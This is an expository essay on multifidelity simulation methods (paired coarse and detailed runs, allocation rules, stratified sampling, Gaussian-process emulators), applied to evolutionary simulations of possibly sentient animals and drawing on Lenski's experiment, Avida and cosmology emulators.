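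The twelve populations have evolved alike in many ways. Blount and colleagues report that all of them grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. Mutations have often spread in the same genes, though rarely at the same position in the DNA. According to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025), Lenski's group had assumed that each beneficial mutation would drive its competitors extinct, but found that branches with different mutations often coexisted for long periods. A coarse model built on the original assumption would have left out this coexistence.

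The largest surprise came after about 31,000 generations, when one population evolved the ability to use citrate. The medium had always contained citrate, but *E. coli* normally can't use it when oxygen is present. By 2018, after more than 65,000 generations, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability. One case in twelve is compatible with the trait evolving within that time in anything from about 0.2% to 38% of histories.

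Blount and other members of Lenski's group restarted the population from frozen samples taken at 16 points in its past and replayed its evolution thousands of times. The trait evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, so some earlier mutation had probably made it possible. Later work found that the trait would have been slightly useful to the ancestor, became harmful as the bacteria adapted to glucose, and became slightly useful again after further mutations.

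Ferguson (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, looked for such turning points in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for space. Ferguson started 200 populations and chose four lineages that had evolved a simple form of learning. To find when learning became likely, Ferguson restarted evolution from every 50th genetic change along each lineage, up to the thousandth, then looked more closely where the odds rose. In each lineage, a single mutation substantially raised the odds of learning, and some mutations took it from rare to nearly inevitable.

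Some mutations matter because later mutations can build on them, though they may have no effect on the organism that first carries them, or may even harm it. A detailed simulation of that organism's life would show nothing unusual. A coarse model could predict every individual's survival correctly and still be wrong about whether a trait that depends on such a mutation evolves.

### Separating chance from history

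In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues devised a way to measure how much of an outcome is due to chance. They took one clone from each of Lenski's populations after 2,000 generations, founded three new populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. Differences between populations with the same founder must be due to chance. Differences between groups with different founders reflect their earlier history, and a change in the average of all 36 reflects adaptation. The founders differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their evolved descendants grew about equally well. Cell size, which was not under direct selection, still depended heavily on the founder.

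Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), applied the same approach to digital organisms. Adaptation mattered more than chance or history when the new environment was unlike the old one, but when the two were similar, adaptation was slower and history played a larger role.

In a larger experiment, Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021) tested whether a longer history has a stronger effect on later evolution. In *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, they evolved ten populations in Avida for an average of 66,074 generations, in an environment that rewarded 38 logical operations with faster reproduction. They took the most common program from each population after 4%, 20% and 100% of that time. Each of these 30 programs founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and these 600 populations evolved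 for a fifth as long as the original ten. One environment rewarded the original 38 operations and 38 new ones, and the other rewarded only the new ones.

With the shortest history, adaptation contributed most to final fitness in both environments, followed by chance and then history. With the longest history, the effect of history was at least as large as that of adaptation in the environment that kept the old rewards, but adaptation still contributed more in the environment that removed them.

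### How closely a coarse history can follow a detailed one

These experiments also indicate how well pairing could work. Let *h* be the share of the variance in an outcome that comes from differences between founders, with the rest due to chance. Two detailed runs from the same founder, with independent chance events, then have a correlation of *h*. One coarse run that shares only the founder with a detailed run cannot be expected to correlate with it more strongly than a second detailed run would. Averaging many coarse runs from each founder removes the coarse model's chance variation, but the correlation with a single detailed run can still be at most √*h*.

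In the digital populations with the shortest history, chance contributed more to fitness than history did, so *h* was below one half. A single coarse run would have a correlation below 0.5 with its detailed partner. Averaging many coarse runs would keep the correlation below about 0.71, so pairing would save at most about half of the detailed runs. Pairing should work better when the founders differ more, as they did after the longest history. It is least necessary for outcomes like growth on maltose, because if nearly every history ends the same way, a few detailed runs are enough without any coarse ones.

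The limit would be higher if both runs also shared their mutations and accidents. But each mutation has to occur in a particular animal, and once an animal dies in one run but survives in the other, the same list of events no longer describes the same history. Luck matters most when a variant is new. A standard approximation in population genetics gives a new mutation with a 1% advantage only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction, so a hawk killing one carrier can determine whether the mutation ever spreads.

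Engineers had a similar problem with turbulence. *Report on the application of multi-level Monte Carlo to wind engineering* (Ayoul-Guilmard, Nobile and colleagues, 2021) summarises several years of work on buildings in uncertain winds. Multilevel Monte Carlo worked well on smooth, stable flows, but the chaotic behaviour of turbulent flows was "incompatible" with using it efficiently. Small differences between paired runs of a chaotic flow grow until the eddies are in different places, and a finer grid only delays this.

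The engineers turned to multifidelity Monte Carlo, which only needs the simulations' results to be correlated, to estimate the wind's drag on a tall building. Two simulations can give different results for every gust and still both show that a stronger wind pushes harder. Similarly, a coarse history might be useless for predicting which lineage wins but still show that animals on cold planets tend to be larger.

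Yes-or-no outcomes are hard to pair for whole histories too. Suppose a trait evolves in 1% of detailed histories. The coarse model also produces it in 1% of histories, but only half of those are histories in which the detailed model produces it. The correlation is then only about 0.5, although the coarse model is wrong in one history in a hundred. Estimating how often the trait evolves to within half a percentage point (one standard error) would take about 400 detailed histories alone, or about 300 with the best use of the coarse model.

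Extinction closely resembles the "barrier option" in Giles's work on finance, which pays depending on whether a price ever crosses a set level. Similarly, a species survives only if its numbers never reach zero. Agreement between coarse and fine runs improves as slowly for barrier options as for digital options.

Ayoul-Guilmard and colleagues describe a way to soften such thresholds when they are based on a graded quantity. For example, the researcher might define intelligence as having a brain above a certain size. Instead of counting the histories that pass this threshold, the researcher estimates the average amount by which brain size exceeds it, counting smaller brains as zero, and repeats this for a range of thresholds. This average changes gradually, so the method works better with it than with a count. The average falls as the threshold rises, at a rate equal to the share of histories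 above the threshold, so the researcher can estimate that share from the slope of a curve fitted to the averages. This doesn't help if the trait depends on a single mutation that either happens or doesn't.

If the researcher samples whole histories at random, the corrected estimate is unbiased even when the correlation is low, but a low correlation barely reduces the number of detailed histories needed. At a correlation of 0.3, the researcher would need 93 instead of 102, and those 93 would contain nearly 19 billion lives.

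### Detailed segments inside coarse histories

A compromise is to simulate only short stretches of a history in detail. The researcher runs many coarse histories, picks moments in them at random, and continues the population from each moment for ten generations in both the coarse and the detailed simulation. Twenty of these segments contain 40 million detailed lives, a fifth as many as a single detailed history. The paired runs have little time to diverge, so they should be much more strongly correlated than runs of 1,000 generations.

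To start a segment, the researcher has to turn a coarse population into a detailed one. *A Methodology to Engineer and Validate Dynamic Multi-level Multi-agent Based Simulations* (Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, 2013) describes how a program can change its level of detail while it runs. In its example, the program stores each vehicle's place in a platoon, then moves the platoon as a single object. To simulate the vehicles individually again, it puts them back in their stored places around the platoon's new position.

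Animals from a coarse history are harder to recreate, because they never existed in detail. A table may give an animal's age and weight, but the detailed program also needs its memories and the wiring of its brain, and many brains would fit the same row. If the researcher fills these in badly, the animals may starve in the first generation for reasons unrelated to the coarse model's errors. The researcher could leave the first few generations of each segment out of the analysis while the population settles, but the animals in those generations would still have lived.

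Segments can show whether the coarse model gets the next ten generations right on average, starting from the kinds of population that model produces. They are better than isolated lives at detecting errors in how animals affect one another, because all the neighbours are detailed too. But they are still not precise enough to detect the 0.1-percentage-point error in the freezers' advantage. With equal numbers of freezers and runners, the detailed runs in twenty segments would measure that advantage with a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points. Close pairing would reduce the standard error.

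Short segments can also miss slow processes. In Lenski's experiment, citrate use first appeared at least 11,000 generations after the point from which it could re-evolve. A ten-generation segment from that interval would almost certainly have contained nothing remarkable. Longer segments would help, but each additional 100 generations adds 20 million lives to simulate.

To study whether a rare trait evolves, a researcher could run detailed segments from a late stage to the end. Detailed runs from generation 900 to 1,000 can correct the estimated chance that the trait appears, given the population at generation 900, but the chance of reaching such a population still comes from the coarse model. If the coarse histories went wrong in generation 200, every later segment starts from a population that might never arise in a detailed simulation, and all the segments could match the coarse model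 even though the history as a whole is wrong. Testing the starting populations requires detailed runs from the beginning, and even one of those contains five times as many lives as the twenty short segments combined.

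## Choosing the number of runs to minimise expected suffering

So far, only detailed lives have counted as harmful, so the researcher could make as many coarse runs as the computer allowed. That is reasonable if the animals in coarse runs certainly feel nothing. But if there is a small chance that they suffer, a hundred thousand coarse runs might do more harm than the detailed runs they replace. The researcher must then decide how many runs of each kind to make. Numerical analysts have already solved the same problem with computing time in place of suffering.

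### Counting suffering in place of computing time

Suppose the researcher makes *N* runs at one level of detail, and each run has variance *V* and takes *C* hours of computing. (Above the coarsest level, a "run" here means a pair, *V* is the variance of the difference between its two results, and *C* covers both.) The level then adds *V*/*N* to the variance of the final estimate. One more run lowers this by about *V*/*N*², so each extra hour lowers it by *V*/(*N*²*C*). If that figure were higher at one level than at another, the researcher could move some hours to the better level and get a more precise answer in the same total time. In the best allocation the figure is therefore equal at all levels, which means that

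*N* is proportional to √(*V*/*C*).

This is Giles's allocation rule. If two levels have equal variances and the runs at one take four times as long, that level gets half as many runs. The total computing time for a target variance of ε² is

(sum of √(*VC*) over all levels)² / ε²,

and most of it goes to the levels where *V* times *C* is largest. If the finest level dominates, the method reduces the total, compared with detailed runs alone, by about the ratio of the variance of the last difference to the variance of a single result. If the coarsest level dominates, the reduction is about the ratio of a coarse run's computing time to a detailed run's.

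The derivation still holds if *C* is the expected suffering per run instead of time. Expected suffering is the probability that a run contains sentient beings times the suffering it would then contain. If a detailed run has a 50% chance of containing a sentient animal, and such an animal would suffer ten units, the expected suffering is five units. The unit doesn't matter, because with two levels the allocation depends only on the suffering ratio *r*, the expected suffering of one coarse run divided by that of one detailed run.

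Giles's theorem assumes that computing time grows steadily from level to level, but expected suffering might stay near zero for every simple model and then jump once the model is detailed enough to be sentient. The allocation rule still works, since it accepts any values of *C*. If so, nearly all of the suffering would come from the one comparison between a model below the jump and a model above it, and the researcher could reduce it most by improving the best model below the jump.

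### What level of detail could support sentience

Nobody knows whether there is such a jump, or where it would be. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, trace much of the disagreement between theories of consciousness to the "critical level of description", the coarsest description of a system that still includes everything its experience depends on. They compare a simulated hurricane, which makes nothing wet because wetness depends on real water, with a simulated calculator, which really does add because addition depends only on the steps of the calculation. Theories differ on which of these a simulated mind resembles.

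According to computational functionalism, consciousness depends on how a system processes information, whatever the system is made of. On this view, a program that processes information as a hungry animal's brain does would feel hunger, while a table that records only whether the animal survived would not. Analytic behaviourists hold that only inputs and outputs matter, so a neural network trained to act exactly like the animal could be as sentient as a simulation of its brain, even if it worked differently inside. They would still not count a row in a table as sentient, because it produces a date of death and almost no behaviour.

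Other theories tie consciousness to the physical system itself. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort 14 objections to digital consciousness by the level of detail they concern and by how strong they are. According to some, consciousness needs a living, self-organising body, so neither the coarse nor the detailed simulation could suffer. Others are ambiguous. For example, critics of the "Neuron Doctrine" deny that the firing of neurons is all that matters in a brain. Campero and colleagues point out that this might mean that the chemistry is essential, or only that a conscious program would need different algorithms. If a program could suffer only when it included processes inside cells, a researcher could use a model of firing neurons as the coarse simulation without causing suffering.

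Many people who have thought about the question think detailed simulations could be sentient. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts, whose median estimate was an 88% chance that brain simulations could in principle have subjective experiences. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important.

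General doubt about digital minds changes how much suffering is at stake, but the best mix of runs depends on what the theories that allow digital suffering imply about coarse models. Suppose the researcher gives a 50% chance to views on which no program can suffer. On the remaining views, a detailed animal certainly can suffer, and a row in a table has one chance in a thousand of suffering as much. The probabilities are then 50% and 0.05%, so *r* is 0.001. If the researcher becomes more sceptical and gives 90% to the first group of views, both probabilities fall fivefold and *r* is still 0.001.

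Bostrom and Shulman (2023) observe in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that many theories of consciousness, read literally, imply that extremely simple software could be conscious to some degree. They think these theories or readings could be wrong, and that significant degrees of consciousness require significant computation and complexity. A coarse animal might therefore have a modest chance of feeling something but very little capacity to suffer. The researcher has to average over such possibilities. With a 1% credence in a theory on which coarse animals suffer a tenth as much as detailed ones, *r* is 0.001 even if it is zero on every other theory, provided that detailed animals suffer equally on all of them.

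The hardest cases are coarse models that still resemble brains. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, define a whole-brain emulation as a computer system that mirrors a brain's causal structure to some chosen level of detail, and suggest that some coarse emulations might arrive before fine ones. A program that merged every thousand neurons into one unit might predict an animal's behaviour very well because it kept the main flow of information through the brain. On a functionalist view, that flow might be enough for the simulated animal to suffer. Making the coarse model more like the detailed one tends to raise the correlation between them, which reduces the number of detailed lives needed, but it may also raise *r*.

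### Small probabilities and large numbers

Bradley and Saad argue that, on current evidence, it would be unreasonable to put the chance that an emulated human has moral interests comparable to ours below 1%. Even at 1%, they argue, the expected harm from mistreating many long-lived copies would be enormous. The expected harm to coarse animals can also add up at much lower probabilities, because a simulation contains so many of them. The evolutionary history in the earlier example contained 200 million lives. If a coarse animal's expected suffering is a millionth of a detailed animal's, one such history contains as much expected suffering as 200 detailed lives.

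An average like this doesn't show how the risk is distributed. All the rows in a table work the same way, so probably either all of them are sentient or none are. Suppose each row has a one-in-a-million chance of being as sentient as a detailed animal. A coarse history then almost certainly harms nobody, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that it contains 200 million suffering animals. The expected suffering is the same as for 200 detailed lives that are certainly sentient. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would set *r* above the average, and someone who ignores very small probabilities would set it to zero.

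### How much suffering remains

With the best coefficient λ, the variance of the corrected estimate is σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*] for *n* detailed runs and *N* coarse ones, where σ is the standard deviation of the detailed results and *N* includes the *n* paired coarse runs. The detailed runs therefore act as a level with variance σ²(1 − ρ²) and suffering 1, and the coarse runs as a level with variance σ²ρ² and suffering *r*. Giles's formula gives a total of

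σ² × (√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*r*)² / ε².

Detailed runs alone would take σ²/ε² to reach the same precision. Dividing one by the other gives the share of suffering that remains:

(√(1 − ρ²) + ρ√*r*)².

The best number of coarse runs per detailed run is ρ/√(*r*(1 − ρ²)). Peherstorfer and colleagues use the same formula with computing time in place of suffering. *Adaptive Machine Learning-Driven Multi-Fidelity Stratified Sampling for Failure Analysis* (Xu and Spence, 2025) applies that version to a tall steel building in strong winds.

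The table shows what it takes to match 100 detailed runs when the correlation is 0.95.

| Suffering ratio *r* | Detailed runs | Coarse runs | Suffering that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | unlimited | 10% |
| 0.001 | 11 | 1,028 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 13 | 387 | 17% |
| 0.1 | 19 | 184 | 38% |
| 1 | 39 | 120 | 159% |

The first row is a limit that the researcher approaches by adding coarse runs. Adding them is fine if *r* is zero, but could be a bad mistake otherwise. The foraging example used 10 pairs and 100,000 coarse runs in place of 102 detailed lives. If *r* is 0.001, those coarse runs contain as much expected suffering as 100 detailed lives, which brings the total to 110, more than the 102 from simulating everything in detail. Using 11 detailed lives and about 1,050 coarse runs gives the same precision with a total of about 12.

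At a correlation of 0.95, the method reduces suffering only if *r* is below about 0.52. This limit is about 0.75 at a correlation of 0.99, 0.39 at 0.9 and 0.07 at 0.5. The test that Peherstorfer and colleagues use to drop coarse models is too lenient for this purpose. With one coarse model and a correlation of 0.95, any *r* below about 9 passes. Passing the test ensures that the formula gives more coarse runs than detailed ones, but not that the method reduces suffering.

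If *r* is zero, the formula reduces to the earlier 1 − ρ², which leaves 75% at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at 0.9 and 2% at 0.99. A better coarse model helps a great deal when coarse animals are certainly not sentient. But if raising the correlation from 0.95 to 0.99 means replacing a table (*r* = 0) with a coarse brain emulation (*r* = 0.1), the remaining share rises from 10% to 21%.

Nobody can measure *r*, so the researcher will probably get it wrong, and it is safer to guess too high. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 and the researcher plans for an *r* of 0.1 when the true value is 0.001. The design then includes more detailed runs than necessary, and the total suffering is 19% of what detailed runs alone would involve, instead of 12%. If the researcher plans for 0.001 and the true value is 0.1, the design includes far too many coarse runs, and the total rises to 114%.

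The same reasoning applies to models of intermediate detail. *Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) makes the general point that a coarse model's contribution depends on both its own properties and the other models in use. In an earlier version of the foraging example, adding 1,000 runs of a program that moved animals around a map by fixed rules reduced the number of detailed lives from ten to two. If each of those simpler creatures has 1% of a detailed animal's expected suffering and the table has none, the 1,000 runs contain as much expected suffering as ten detailed lives, so the design is worse than the original ten pairs. The allocation rule gives 2 detailed lives and about 44 intermediate ones, for a total expected suffering equal to that of 2.4 detailed lives. The intermediate program remains worth using until its creatures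 have about 35% of a detailed animal's expected suffering.

### What a pilot can tell the researcher

The remaining share also depends on the correlation, which the researcher has to estimate from a pilot. Stanley and colleagues write that researchers with small budgets can often run only 5 to 20 pilot samples. They also find that errors in the correlation affect the precision of the final estimate much more than errors in the standard deviations do.

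The next table shows what a pilot with an observed correlation of 0.95 would imply. The intervals come from the standard method, which assumes that the results roughly follow a bell curve.

| Pilot pairs | 95% interval for the true correlation | Suffering that remains if *r* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.42 to 0.997 | 82% to 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 36% to 2% |
| 20 | 0.88 to 0.98 | 23% to 4% |
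| 50 | 0.91 to 0.97 | 17% to 6% |

After ten pairs, the method might avoid anywhere from nearly two thirds of the suffering to nearly all of it. If the true correlation is 0.80, the planned ten lives give a standard error of 0.03 instead of the target of 0.016, and the researcher needs about 37 lives to reach that target. A pilot of 50 lives would estimate the correlation fairly well, but that is about half of the 102 lives that a design without coarse runs would use.

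Too few pilot samples lead to a poor design, and too many use up the budget for the final estimate. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Coons, Jivani and Huan, 2025) presents a method for deciding when to stop pilot sampling. The method starts from prior knowledge about how the models relate, updates it with the pilot results, and predicts whether further pilot samples would be worthwhile. In tests, it did about as well as estimators that already had the true values. A researcher who wants to spare animals could base the prior knowledge on comparisons between several non-sentient models, which might indicate how the next level up will behave. But those comparisons could be misleading if sentience itself changes how an animal behaves.

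Dai and colleagues found that counting the pilot lives in the final average makes the pilot much less wasteful, but it also introduces a small bias. *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026) states that the weights must be independent of the samples in the final estimate to avoid this bias. A researcher who fixes the number of lives in advance can meet this condition without discarding any lives. With ten lives, the researcher calculates λ from the first five and uses it to correct the other five, then does the reverse and averages the two results. Each λ is imprecise because it comes from only five lives, which makes the average less precise but doesn't bias it.

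### Simulating fewer of the worst lives

Some lives contain much more suffering than others. As with the droughts earlier, the researcher can simulate the lives with more suffering less often, provided that each class of lives gets its own estimate, weighted by how common the class is. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. Xu and Spence sort their cases by a quantity that is quick to compute and closely related to the final result. For simulated animals, the researcher can use the coarse run to sort lives before simulating any in detail.

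If a class makes up a share *w* of all lives and its results have a standard deviation *s*, then *n* runs from that class add *w*²*s*²/*n* to the variance of the estimate. Putting *w*²*s*² in place of *V* in Giles's rule gives

*n* proportional to *ws*/√*C*,

where *C* is now the expected suffering of a life in that class. If a life in one class involves nine times as much suffering as a life in another, its class gets a third as many runs as it otherwise would.

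In the earlier example with droughts, the coarse model was too optimistic by 0.02 in wet years and by 0.10 in the quarter of years that are droughts. Suppose the differences between detailed and coarse results have a standard deviation of 0.03 within wet years and 0.05 within droughts. Together, these figures give the overall standard deviation of 0.05 from the foraging example. Suppose also that a drought life contains nine times as much suffering as a wet-year life, and that coarse lives contain none. The table compares four ways to reach a standard error of 0.005.

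| Design | Wet-year lives | Drought lives | Total suffering (one wet-year life = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no classes | 75 | 25 | 300 |
| Classes sampled in proportion | 39 | 13 | 156 |
| Fewest lives | 32 | 17 | 185 |
| Least suffering | 54 | 10 | 144 |

Most of the saving comes from using classes, because the researcher knows exactly how common droughts are and no longer has to average out chance variation in the number of droughts sampled. The best allocation then saves another 8%, using 64 lives. The design with the fewest lives uses only 49, but it causes 28% more suffering because it samples droughts heavily.

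Xu and Spence take the same number of runs from every class. Methods for studying rare failures often go further and seek out extreme cases. Chaudhuri and Willcox (2026), in *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation computational tools via multifidelity methods*, describe importance sampling, in which the researcher uses low-fidelity models to find the conditions that lead to failure and concentrates runs there. This is sensible for a bridge, but a researcher who used it to estimate how often animals starve would be deliberately simulating starving animals. Taking suffering into account when allocating runs moderates this, but the worst lives may still be the most informative.

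The allocation rule always assigns some lives to the worst class, as long as the results in that class vary and its suffering is finite. Sampling only wet years would bias the estimate, and simulating more wet-year lives would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong figure. Without any lives from the worst class, the researcher also can't estimate its standard deviation, and so can't use the rule to calculate how many lives it needed. Xu and Spence therefore require the classes to cover every possible case.

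A researcher who leaves out the worst lives can sometimes limit the resulting error. Foraging success lies between 0 and 1, so if the coarse model identifies the worst 1% of lives and the researcher never simulates them in detail, the overall average is still known to within a range 0.01 wide. That may be precise enough for average foraging success, but not for the freezers' advantage over the runners, where an error of 0.001 was enough to change which type dominated. Natural selection is also often strongest in harsh conditions, so the lives a researcher would most like to avoid simulating may determine what evolves.

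### Reusing the records of detailed lives

The researcher can reuse the results of a detailed life many times. Chaudhuri and Willcox note that multifidelity methods can treat earlier data and samples as additional sources of information. If the researcher keeps the starting conditions, the list of outside events and the results of each detailed life, any later coarse model can run on the same events. A programmer who changes the coarse model after the pairs are finished therefore needs new coarse runs but no new detailed lives.

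Reusing the same recorded lives can hide errors. If the ten recorded animals happened to be unusually good at finding food, every estimate that relies on them will be too high, and trying more coarse models won't reveal this. A researcher who adjusts a coarse model until it matches the records will also see almost no difference between the two, even if the model does badly on other animals. Xu and Spence avoid this second error by training their neural network on one set of detailed runs and calculating the correction from another. If those runs were simulated animals, the lives used for training would also count towards the total suffering.

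The records are also useless for questions the researcher didn't think of. Suppose the researcher saved only how often each animal found food and now wants to know how often it slept. The computer could repeat each life exactly by using the same random numbers, but there is a long-standing question about whether such repetition would cause any more suffering.

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom asks whether two brains in identical states have two experiences (Duplication) or share one (Unification). If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to it on that ground. Bostrom finds this hard to believe. He adds that the universe may well be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain probably exists somewhere already. Unification would then imply that nobody can cause pain, since the same pain would already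 exist elsewhere. It would also imply that a person's experience could depend on events in distant galaxies or millions of years ago.

Bostrom found only one explicit defence of Unification, by the philosopher Arnold Zuboff. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, with surgeons swapping them piece by piece until each brain's matter is at the other end. There seems to be no moment at which a person moves across the table, so Zuboff concluded that the person was at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about who the person is, and that there can be two streams of experience throughout, whatever we say about whose they are.

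Bostrom and Shulman apply the same view to software, holding that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right, repeating a life is as bad as simulating a new one, and a researcher who gives Unification a 10% chance should count a repeated life as nine tenths of a new one. A repeated life is also less useful for most purposes, because it doesn't enlarge the sample. The researcher would do better to store everything about each animal the first time, however much memory that takes. Reading a stored record is very unlikely to cause suffering, because the computer doesn't repeat the processing that might have produced an experience.

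Engineers often guard against hardware faults by running a program on two machines and comparing the results. On Bostrom's view, doing this with a simulated animal would double the suffering. Duplicating each small component inside a single machine can also guard against faults, but he argues that it would not double the suffering as long as the signals from each pair merge before the next step, because neither half would then carry out the whole computation independently.

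Saving an animal's state can also avoid repeating some hardship. If the researcher wants to see how one-year-old animals respond to hawks, the program can raise one animal, save its complete state on its first birthday, and start ten continuations from there. The hardships of the first year then happen once instead of ten times. But the ten results all reflect the same upbringing. If results that share an upbringing have a correlation of 0.3, the ten continuations give only about as much information as 2.7 independent lives.

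## Emulators fitted to many coarse runs and a few detailed ones

The methods so far estimate a single average. A researcher may instead want to know how the result changes with the climate, the number of predators or the mutation rate. Trying five values of each of the three settings gives 125 combinations, and simulating ten detailed lives for each combination would mean 1,250 lives. With ten settings, there would be nearly ten million combinations.

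An emulator is a statistical model that predicts a simulation's output at settings nobody has run. Researchers can fit one mostly to coarse runs, which cover the whole range of settings, and correct it with detailed runs at a few settings.

### How a Gaussian process fills the gaps

Most of the emulators in this section use a Gaussian process. This is a way to turn the assumption that similar settings give similar results into predictions with error margins. The researcher treats the unknown curve, such as foraging success at each temperature, as a random draw from a large family of curves. In this family, the results at any group of settings follow a joint bell curve, and the correlation between two results falls as their settings get further apart. A common choice for the correlation at a distance *d* is

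exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²),

where ℓ is the length scale. If ℓ is 10 degrees, results have a correlation of 0.88 at temperatures 5 degrees apart, 0.61 at 10 degrees and only 0.01 at 30 degrees.

After each run, curves that pass far from its result become much less probable. The prediction at a new setting is the average of the curves there, weighted by their updated probabilities. This average equals a weighted sum of the known results. The spread of the curves gives an uncertainty band that widens with distance from the runs.

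### Emulating the difference between two simulations

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2000), in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code*, combined a few slow runs with many fast ones, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Their model is

detailed(*x*) = *a* × coarse(*x*) + discrepancy(*x*),

where *x* stands for the settings, *a* is a fixed number and the discrepancy is a Gaussian process. The number *a* rescales a coarse model that exaggerates, much as λ does in the control variate, and the discrepancy covers whatever rescaling can't fix.

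To fit the model, the researcher first fits a Gaussian process to the coarse runs. The researcher then subtracts *a* times the coarse result from each detailed result and fits another Gaussian process to what is left. *a*, the length scale and the typical size of the discrepancy are usually set to the values that make the detailed results most probable.

Suppose the researcher makes coarse runs at every temperature and simulates ten pairs of lives at each of three temperatures.

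| Temperature | Coarse foraging success | Detailed foraging success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 0.26 | 0.24 | −0.02 |
| 15 degrees | 0.32 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| 25 degrees | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.08 |

As in the earlier foraging example, ten pairs give each difference a standard error of 0.016. For simplicity, let *a* be 1, the length scale 10 degrees and the typical size of the discrepancy 0.05. The predicted difference at 20 degrees is then 0.57 times the difference at 15 degrees, plus 0.50 times the one at 25, minus 0.08 times the one at 5. This is −0.061, with a 95% band of plus or minus 0.028. If the coarse result at 20 degrees is 0.33, the emulator predicts a detailed result between 0.24 and 0.30. The band at 20 degrees is about as narrow as the one at 15 degrees, where ten animals were simulated in detail.

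The band's width depends heavily on the length scale ℓ. If ℓ were 5 degrees instead of 10, the band at 20 degrees would be plus or minus 0.062, more than twice as wide. Results at three temperatures give little basis for choosing between the two length scales.

Once the researcher has chosen a length scale, the width of the band depends only on where the detailed runs are and how noisy they are, not on their results. The researcher can therefore compare designs before simulating any animal in detail. For temperatures from 0 to 30 degrees, the band is widest at the two ends, at about plus or minus 0.05, so the next detailed lives should be simulated at one of them. By symmetry, ten more lives would help equally at either end. If hot years bring drought and more suffering, the researcher should start with the cold end.

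### Three detailed runs in cosmology

The strongest evidence that a few detailed runs can be enough comes from simulations of the universe, which follow dark matter particles as gravity pulls them into clumps. Cosmologists summarise the result as the matter power spectrum, a curve that shows how unevenly matter is spread at each distance scale. They need this curve for millions of combinations of settings, such as the density of matter, but can run at most a few thousand detailed simulations.

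Ho, Bird and Shelton (2021), in *Multi-Fidelity Emulation for the Matter Power Spectrum using Gaussian Processes*, varied five settings and fitted an emulator to 50 coarse simulations with about 2 million particles each and 3 detailed ones with about 134 million each. They tested it on 10 detailed simulations not used in the fitting. A version with a fixed *a* had an average error below 2% at every scale. A version in which *a* can change with the settings had an average error of about 1% or less and a worst error of about 2%. This second version did better at every scale than an emulator fitted to 11 detailed simulations alone, and used about a third as much computing.

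Ho and colleagues measured these errors against the detailed simulation, not the real universe.

They chose the three settings for the detailed simulations using only coarse runs. For each candidate set of settings, they fitted an emulator to only the coarse runs at those settings and checked how well it predicted the other coarse runs. They then ran the detailed simulations at the set that gave the best predictions. This helped them avoid the worst choices, and someone simulating animals could choose settings the same way before simulating any detailed lives. This method assumes that the settings that matter in the coarse simulation also matter in the detailed one. If the coarse animals have no memory, for example, coarse runs can't show that memory matters most where food is scattered.

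Increasing the number of detailed runs from three to nine left the average error about the same but noticeably reduced the worst error. Adding coarse runs helped until there were about 40.

The emulator did much worse for the early universe, with an error of around 10% at small scales about ten billion years ago. The particles start on a regular grid, and traces of the grid still showed in the coarse simulations at that time, so they contained almost no useful information at those scales. Ho, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *MF-Box*, solved this by adding coarse simulations of a smaller region, with the same number of particles packed more closely. With 60 coarse runs of each kind and 3 detailed ones, they kept the error below 3% on 10 held-out simulations, across more than eleven billion years of cosmic history. The older emulators' error reached about 20% at the earliest time. The large-region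 runs were accurate at large scales and the small-region runs at small scales, so combining them worked far better than using either kind alone would have.

Larger projects have since used the same approach. *Small-scale Lyman alpha forest cosmology with PRIYA* (2025), which concerns how hydrogen gas absorbs light travelling towards us, again uses 3 detailed runs. Yang, Bird and Ho (2025), in *Ten-parameter simulation suite for cosmological emulation beyond ΛCDM*, varied ten simulation settings in a suite called Goku. They aimed for a 5% error over a wide range of settings and 1% over a narrower one, and estimate that the coarse runs saved 94% of the computing.

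| Emulator | Coarse runs | Detailed runs for fitting | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, first version | 50 | 3 | 10 held-out detailed runs |
| MF-Box | 120 | 3 | 10 held-out detailed runs |
| PRIYA | 60 | 3 | Leaving out one run at a time |
| Goku, wide range | 1,128 | 21 | Leaving out one run at a time |
| Goku, narrow range | 1,128 | 15 | Leaving out one run at a time |

The number of runs needed to fit an emulator grows quickly with the number of settings. Yang and colleagues cite a rule that the error falls roughly as *n*^(−ν/*d*), where *n* is the number of runs, *d* is the number of settings and ν depends on the emulator. If ν is 5, halving the error takes twice as many runs with five settings, four times as many with ten, and about a thousand times as many with fifty.

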